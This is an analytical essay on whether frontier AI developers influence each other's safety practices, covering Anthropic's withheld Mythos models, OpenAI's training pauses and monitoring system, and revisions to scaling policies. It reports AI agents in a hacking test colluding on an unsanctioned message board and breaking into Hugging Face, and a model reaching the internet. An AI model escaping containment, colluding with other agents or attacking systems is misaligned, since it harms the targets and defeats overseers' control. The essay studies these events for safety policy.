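xAI faced more visible peer pressure after it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. In August, xAI published a report that described filters for biological and chemical weapons. But it had also just agreed to follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, so its rivals' criticism was not the only pressure on it.

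### Holding back a model that is good at hacking

OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic revived the practice with much more dangerous models. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, the company first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from the general public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. In the meantime, Anthropic gave access only to a few partners that were defending against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

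The best-documented case of a rival doing something similar is OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that the model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, and TechSpot reported that it slowed the release. But Astra was on sale by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described its launch. OpenAI therefore waited at most five weeks, compared with Anthropic's four months. It may have needed less time because it had begun to strengthen its safeguards in July.

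Waiting to release a model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, so its value depends on how soon another developer releases a comparable model. By Anthropic's account, China's GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos by October, eight months after Anthropic first had its own models and about four months after it made them generally available. The wait came early enough to be useful, but extending it much further would have added less and less protection, and Anthropic would have lost more customers.

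Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, has usually published its models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model privately, without its developer's filters. Once a model like this is nearly as good as Mythos, a careful American developer can still stop its own model from helping attackers, but they can use the open one instead. Defenders still benefit from the months they had before that model was available.

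Restricted access may also slow down the competitors that reduce its value. Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's models have helped Chinese developers in this way. A developer can't easily distil a model that only a few trusted partners can use.

### OpenAI's pauses and containment rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had left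 out the filters it uses in its products to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each type of work before letting it resume. In August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI announced a new monitoring system in the same post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

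1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces.
2. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.
3. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

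OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a large expense for a company short of computing power, and customers never see the monitoring. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

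OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November it described its new rules for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

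OpenAI also wants to prepare a safety case before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries have used them for years. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an "aspirational north star," because nobody knows how to make an AI model's safety case as rigorous as a nuclear reactor's.

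Anthropic had once made a similar promise. Its old RSP required an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level before its models could do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, as Williams and Freund note, though its risk reports cover some of the same material. OpenAI adopted a version of the idea seven months after Anthropic dropped the promise.

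The RSP now commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund added this to their analysis as a point in Anthropic's favour because it supports a race to the top. Whether Anthropic matches OpenAI's containment rules is a good test of this commitment. Anthropic has taken at least one similar step, since Zarkesh reports that it delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved many researchers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety. OpenAI's hold had been public since August, but Zarkesh's account doesn't show that it influenced Anthropic.

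### Publishing pretraining loss

The clearest case of imitation began on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that frontier developers normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a measure for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

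Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits. Each would promise not to train a model past a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

The figures let outsiders such as governments and journalists learn that OpenAI's loss was falling faster, which they could not have known before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. However, OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord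 worried that the acceleration might come from the method of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own figures, and on 4 December Anthropic did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article valuable and wrote that he was "responding in kind" with Anthropic's loss curve. In this case, Anthropic openly acknowledged that it was following a rival. No customer had asked for the data. Anthropic seems to have published it because a competitor had taken a risk and been praised by outsiders, and Anthropic would have looked secretive if it had stayed silent.

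Anthropic copied the disclosure but not the proposal. It objects mainly that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Anthropic's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

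Kaplan also warns that developers could change their figures by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss might also lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning. That could be more dangerous, because a model trained that way can learn to earn its reward without doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share such data with OpenAI and others.

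In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It included Anthropic's internal figures. Two months later, OpenAI responded with a different measure rather than its own version of these.

Both companies may have picked measures that suit them. A week before Kaplan's article, Zarkesh warned that every method of slowing down would affect each developer's competitive position differently. He added that even Anthropic might struggle to separate its reasonable objections from its interests. Kaplan's objections are good, and Mowshowitz had already raised some of them while praising OpenAI. But disagreeing about measures also lets both companies continue without a limit.

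The disclosures also had some promotional value. Anthropic's charts end with three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the last is well ahead of any model Anthropic sells, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's figures also included an unreleased model. A developer that is doing well has less to lose by publishing such a chart than one that is falling behind, so those behind may be slower to publish theirs.

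### Developers that did not follow

Companies faced no penalty for breaking the Seoul promise, and several broke it. Stelling and colleagues counted only 12 companies with frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least four of the 16 signatories had none. The signatories without one included the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu. Two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed.

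The absence of Chinese developers fits Amodei's account, in which competition for staff is much of what pushes developers to adopt each other's safety practices. A Chinese developer rarely loses a candidate to Anthropic. It doesn't compete with Anthropic for many customers either, since Anthropic refuses to serve companies under Chinese control. This competition therefore puts little pressure on Z.ai, whose latest model is nearly as good at hacking as Mythos.

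Chinese developers also face less pressure from Western governments and journalists, so comparing them with American developers can't show which pressure matters most. Mistral is a slightly more informative example. It competes with American developers for European customers and had made a public promise to governments, but it still didn't produce a framework by the deadline.

### What caused the changes

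In its post, OpenAI attributes the August 2026 changes to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability, and doesn't mention a competitor. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also link the pause to OpenAI's own models. The lack of any mention of a competitor proves little by itself, because companies seldom credit their rivals. But the timing and content of the changes support OpenAI's account. It acted straight after the attack, and most of the new rules deal with ways an agent might reach the internet or hide what it is doing.

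OpenAI could not simply have copied these rules from Anthropic, whose models had also broken into real systems during tests. Meta disclosed a similar incident. No company led the others on containment, and each was learning from its own failures.

The California lawsuit came too late to have caused most of the changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By then both pauses had ended and OpenAI had published its guidelines for safety cases. The lawsuit may have affected the timing or wording of *Managing frontier AI risk*, which appeared two days later. Fear of being sued could still have influenced OpenAI in August.

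The government's influence is harder to judge. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding, which gave the companies a reason to show that they could regulate themselves.

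The accord came after OpenAI's first pause and most of its second, so it can't explain either. It may have contributed to the publication of pretraining loss figures, which Altman linked to the companies' promise in the accord to develop common standards. Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier may also have had an influence, since Pachocki's article links to it. The Hugging Face attack had made the subject more urgent. Governments have had a more direct effect on frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with the company's obligations under the EU's AI Act.

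Employees also put pressure on OpenAI. Siddiqui writes that several resignations and viral warnings from former researchers came before Altman told staff in September that he was open to a joint pause with other developers. This resembles the contest for staff that Amodei describes, although the researchers were worried about the whole industry, not only OpenAI. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which made slowing down look like less of a sacrifice.

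Some of what looks like a response to competition may be people applying the same judgement at a new company. OpenAI, for example, hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026. Amodei's story about recruits also has a weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, which may give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter in hiring. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. The public benefits even if rivals improve because of a mistaken belief, at least until the rivals notice the mistake.

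For safety frameworks, there is good evidence for CA23's view that some competitors' practices would have been worse without Anthropic. METR, a small non-profit, had the idea and governments set the deadline, but the proposal would have been easier to dismiss if no frontier developer had adopted it. Anthropic's public refusal to loosen its terms for the Pentagon may also have helped bring about OpenAI's revised contract.

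Anthropic may deserve some credit for what OpenAI did in August. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards for a model at the "Critical" threshold during development, not only at release. Once OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that threshold, it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Without a framework, OpenAI would have had no agreed threshold and no rule about what to do next. But it had started to restrict its research before it reached that conclusion about Astra, and it said it needed a broader approach than its framework provided.

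The incidents therefore seem to have done more than Anthropic's example to produce the most demanding changes. Before July 2026, OpenAI had known about Anthropic's safety practices for almost three years without applying its own strictest monitoring to all its research or cutting frontier training off from the internet. It did both within months of the attack. Anthropic had more effect on less demanding practices, such as writing frameworks, and on what people inside and outside the industry expect of a developer after something goes wrong.

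Developers can also copy weaknesses in each other's safety policies. In the second version of its RSP, from 2024, Anthropic broadened a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that following its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules, and OpenAI added a clause like Anthropic's that April. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk against their competitors, all their standards could weaken together. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Williams and Freund feared that others would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI instead tightened its safeguards, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

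## Can the safety leader keep its own standards, and does it speed up the race?

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had the safeguards for that level. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Rivals can follow a standard only while the leader keeps it, so Anthropic's reasons matter to the whole strategy of competing on safety.

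### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* reports that the company also blamed politics, saying policymakers now cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that no careful developer has faced this choice so far, so it gave up the promise because of harm it expected rather than harm that had already happened.

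The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, as Williams and Freund explain, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Some of the safeguards may also have been impossible to implement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says that the strictest security standards for protecting a model's weights, such as Security Level 5 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, are not currently possible. A promise to pause until the company met such a standard could have meant stopping for years. Anthropic now lists Level 4, which is meant to stop theft by governments, only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

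The promise was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a broader clause, which required only that a less careful rival be close to one of Anthropic's thresholds. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

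The biggest change is to Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did less. It now starts from looser ones, which it will tighten if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Its existing protections remain in place.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind when the time came to pause. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. Or it could admit that it would not keep the promise, and publish more about its risks instead. They prefer the third option. But they point out that a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning, and that a report in which a company admits to unacceptable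 risk while defending a release will not get the same reaction. How much this loss matters depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which Williams and Freund already doubted.

Their fear that other companies would use the change as an excuse has not come true at OpenAI so far. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks there was less to lose in the first place. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf says that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its products do now, and that it is dropping a "veneer of safety." This criticism is about what the policy covered, so it would apply equally if Anthropic had kept its promise.

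### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
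| All close competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case that worries people most. Close races are normal. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reprints in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. A single careless competitor, in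 China or anywhere else, would release Anthropic from the promise to match careful ones. The promise to copy one better safeguard is much easier to trigger and supports a race to the top most directly, but it is the weakest of the three.

All three promises require evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often not have enough. When Anthropic does not know what competitors are doing, the looser standard now stays in place, whereas under the old policy the strict one did. A competitor could change this by publishing good evidence of its own safeguards, which would oblige Anthropic to respond. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

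Google DeepMind and OpenAI also added provisions about competitors to their frameworks in 2025. Before OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a less careful developer, it must confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model counted as "critical" only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a competitor's release of an equally dangerous model could have taken Meta's model out of that category.

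Clauses like these can lead even developers that would rather be strict to lower their standards. Suppose developer A blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests, B blocks 90 and C blocks 70. If A and B may relax as long as they stay slightly better than the worst competitor, B can drop to 71 per cent and A to 72, although C has changed nothing. If C's own policy compares it with a freely available model that has no filters, C can drop too, and A and B can then drop further. OpenAI's conditions, especially the need to announce each step, would slow this process, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

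One can reasonably argue for such clauses when the danger is misuse. A terrorist who can easily use C's model gains little from a gap in A's filters, so those filters may inconvenience A's customers without making anyone safer. The argument fails for loss of control. If C's model might escape human control, relaxing A's safeguards adds a second risk of disaster without reducing the first, so a competitor's low standard is a poor reason to relax them.

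Two of Anthropic's rules limit how far it can lower its standards. It has promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other developers do. And if it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy decide.

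### Nine complaints and nine sacrifices

In the criticism that prompted Amodei's reply of October 2026, Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, and listed nine reasons for doubt, which Mowshowitz summarises. Four concern speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, spent heavily on using computing power to accelerate AI research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. The other five concern its promises and its candour:

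- version 3.0 of the RSP
- a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used inside the company
- the letter to Congress that blamed break-ins by Claude on a misconfiguration
- the remark that "you can't do safety from second place," made after the White House accord
- a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill

Amodei replied that the four items about speed were ordinary business and came before his call to slow the industry down. He defended the RSP and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the last three matters better. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He gave few figures, so the entries below on costs and benefits are partly judgement.

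| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Benefit to its business | Main danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political hostility | Makes rivals do some of what it already did | Misuse and loss of control |
| Strict biology filters | Lost or irritated customers | Little, apart from avoiding a scandal | Misuse |
| Holding back the Mythos models for four months | Sales and part of its lead | Publicity, and less chance for rivals to copy the models | Misuse, mainly hacking |
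| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a call for regulation | Political hostility | Influence over future rules | Misuse and loss of control |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million and other federal business | A surge of new users | Misuse by governments |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Some political friction | Slows Chinese competitors | Misuse, and a faster race with China |
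| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | May make its models harder to copy | Misuse |
| Publishing detailed risk reports and descriptions of its models | Staff time and bad publicity | Reputation with staff and cautious customers | Misuse and loss of control |
| Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the valuation it listed at | Goodwill | None directly |

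Four of the decisions clearly cost Anthropic sales: the biology filters, the Mythos delay, the quarrel with the Pentagon and the refusal to serve Chinese-controlled companies. The biology filters are the best evidence of sincerity, because they brought the company so little in return. Support for export controls is the weakest evidence, since Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, and the controls hurt some of its competitors. The gift of stock has an enormous paper value, but the company's shareholders pay for it, and it will make models safer only if the fund spends the money on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions came at a substantial cost and finds no nefarious motive in them, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

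Most of the sacrifices concern misuse. Only the support for state laws, the policy essay and the published reports deal substantially with loss of control, and they work by informing or regulating developers. None of the nine was a decision to train more slowly because Anthropic might not be able to control the result. The list is therefore a weak reply to Calvin's four complaints about speed. The activities Calvin complains about are ordinary business, but at a frontier developer that consists largely of making AI more capable, and strict filters on today's model don't give anyone more time to prepare for the next one.

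A large sacrifice that brings Anthropic nothing in return is good evidence of its motives, but rivals have little commercial reason to copy it. They are more likely to copy a practice that also helps their business, such as publishing a report that reassures large customers. The practices that spread through a race to the top may therefore be the ones critics can most easily dismiss as self-interested.

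### A delay that the policy did not force

On 30 November 2026, less than six weeks after that exchange, Amodei announced a decision that does concern loss of control. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no safety or security incident had led to the delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas (2026)) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that make models more capable and run them.

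Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If a competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half the lead. How much ground the company actually loses depends on what else it does in the meantime. Reinforcement learning can improve a model that has already finished pretraining, and Anthropic itself argues that it has produced much of the recent progress. A six-week delay in pretraining alone would therefore set the company back by less than six weeks. Also moving people out of reinforcement learning makes the sacrifice more convincing.

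Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and no promise in the RSP obviously required it. Anthropic chose it nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, which counts against the view that it dropped that commitment because it had stopped caring about safety. But the managers who chose the delay can also end it when they like. OpenAI, which has no comparable safety brand, had paused some of its training months earlier. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

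### Does the safety brand speed up the race?

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic deserves "a great deal of credit" for the delay and for letting in outside evaluators, but finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify. The objection is that people who worry about AI give their labour or money to the developer they consider safest, which uses these resources to build more capable models. Its rivals then speed up to compete. On this view, a more successful safety brand leaves everyone less time to make AI safe.

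Zarkesh's own career shows how concern about AI can lead a skilled person to improve a frontier developer's models. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, largely out of a belief that the people building powerful AI should understand its risks. Zarkesh did reinforcement learning research to make Claude better at using a computer, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. The effect on the race depends on what such people would have done otherwise. Someone who would have gone to OpenAI doesn't add to the total effort at frontier developers, while someone who would have worked at a university or a non-profit does. Nobody has published figures on how many of Anthropic's staff fall into each group.

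Investors have given Anthropic a great deal of money. It was valued at $380 billion around February, when it dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its November listing valued it at $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion. Karpf gives a simpler reason than safety for investors' interest, which is that by September the company had been profitable for two quarters in a row, was outcompeting OpenAI and was talking of a $30 trillion market.

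Customers also seem to have chosen Claude mainly because it works well, especially for programming. This weakens the case that Anthropic's safety brand speeds up the race, but it weakens the case for a race to the top just as much. If safety wins few customers, it brings in little money for building more capable models and puts little commercial pressure on rivals. Anthropic's defenders can't easily claim that the brand changes OpenAI's behaviour without also helping Anthropic grow.

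The objection rests on more than the brand. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Both companies had strong reasons to pursue that without Anthropic, so its contribution is hard to measure. But Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

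His own test is whether AI poses less risk than it would if Anthropic didn't exist. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe falls by half a percentage point for every extra month the world has to prepare, and that Anthropic's presence brings the most dangerous models forward by six months. Anthropic would then pass the test only if its example and its research cut the risk by more than three percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is over these numbers. Two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether it passes if one thinks it has brought dangerous AI forward by two weeks and the other thinks it has done so by a year.

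### When a company believes in its own safety

A developer's belief in its own safety can affect its decisions even if the belief brings in no money. Ben Thompson, who writes about the business strategy of technology companies, argues that this belief gives Anthropic licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the US government. His example in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) is the release of Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public, then put Fable on sale in June. The government soon learned of a way round Fable's safeguards and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but argued that the weakness was minor.

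Thompson asks why a company that thought Mythos so dangerous released Fable at all, and why it then resisted a government that was doing what Anthropic claims to want. Part of the answer is that developers lose money if cheaper models catch up before they have recovered their costs, which gives them reason to sell while they are ahead. Thompson thinks Anthropic differs from other companies in how it justifies such decisions. Thompson also thinks Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos was justified, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its warnings of danger are only marketing. The same belief that can excuse a quick release may also have led Anthropic to wait four months before releasing Fable.

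Zarkesh describes the belief from the inside. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it was desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. Each step is easier to defend if the alternative is to let a less responsible company lead. Anthropic therefore has a reason to think badly of its competitors, because trusting them more would make its own speed harder to justify.

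That could do real damage, because slowing down together requires trust. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's publication of its pretraining loss a "true olive branch" and worries that Anthropic will struggle to respond in the same spirit. On 4 December, eight days after the letter appeared, Anthropic published its own figures but rejected OpenAI's proposed limit. Despite their rivalry with Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal for slowing down, Karpf reports. Altman had said in July that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

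Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he notes that AI companies' leaders say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others would. He isn't sure whether this makes it right to build the technology, but he argues that anyone who builds it also has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He complains that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

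This demanding standard suggests judging Anthropic by whether it is trying to end the race that it gives as its reason for taking part, rather than by counting its sacrifices. Eleven days after Soares's essay, Amodei called for laws that would block the training of models beyond certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Soares could fairly answer that a law that only slows the race leaves the danger in place, though Amodei was no longer asking people simply to trust the safest competitor.

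The broadest attack came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Its signatories accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors, staff and the public while it races to build self-improving AI. More than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates, Soares, campaigners for a pause and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in a statement, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

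The range of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but some want it to stop while others object to its support for regulation. A few run or fund AI companies themselves. Their best point is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while, according to the Center for AI Safety, presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Their charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges is less fair, since it published the new RSP with an explanation and the press covered it widely. They also compare Anthropic with its own ideals rather than with its rivals, so their statement can't settle whether the industry would be safer without Anthropic.

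### Does influence depend on being at the frontier?

Amodei answers the acceleration objection by arguing that a company outside the frontier would have much less influence over other developers. CA23, though critical of Anthropic's strategy, agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic adds that a developer that falls behind loses the ability to do safety research. Researchers can't study how the most capable models deceive their overseers without access to those models.

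The record supports a weaker version of this claim. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model, and other companies followed. METR's idea was harder to dismiss once a serious competitor backed it, but Anthropic didn't have to be in first place to be that competitor.

Holding back a dangerous model is different because it helps only if the developer is ahead. Anthropic could give defenders time by delaying Mythos only because the model was better at hacking than its competitors. If a company six months behind had withheld its model, that wouldn't have protected anyone, since attackers would already have had an equally good one. The lead also let Anthropic give up several months without dropping out of the race.

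So Anthropic seems to need to be close to the frontier to influence what other companies write and publish, and it needs to be in front to control when a new danger becomes public. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's stated strategy was once to stay close without accelerating the field. That strategy may not have been stable, because in a market where customers choose the most capable model, a company that always stays slightly behind may lose the revenue it needs to stay close. But a company that needs to lead in order to exercise restraint should be able to show that it uses its lead to do so. Anthropic gave up several months of its lead with Mythos, and the pretraining delay has so far added six weeks to that.

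### What the stock-market listing changes

Public shareholders will have almost no power to make Anthropic less careful. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Investors who dislike the biology filters can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders, and investors who want Anthropic to slow down can't force it to either. The founders lose their control once fewer than three of them have been left in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though its terms can change.

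Investors can still influence the company without votes. Anthropic may need to sell more shares to pay for computing power, and many of its staff own stock. Before the listing, employees could disagree about how much a delay had cost. Now, if a safety measure lowers the share price, everyone at the company can see the loss the same day. But staff who can sell their shares may also find it easier to resign over safety, since leaving no longer means giving up wealth they haven't been able to cash in.

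Some investors may favour caution. Thompson writes that Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, appears to have been the company that reported the weakness in Fable's safeguards. An owner with other businesses to protect may worry more about an accident than about a few months of lost sales. A large accident could also destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however many people an accident harms, so they have too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.

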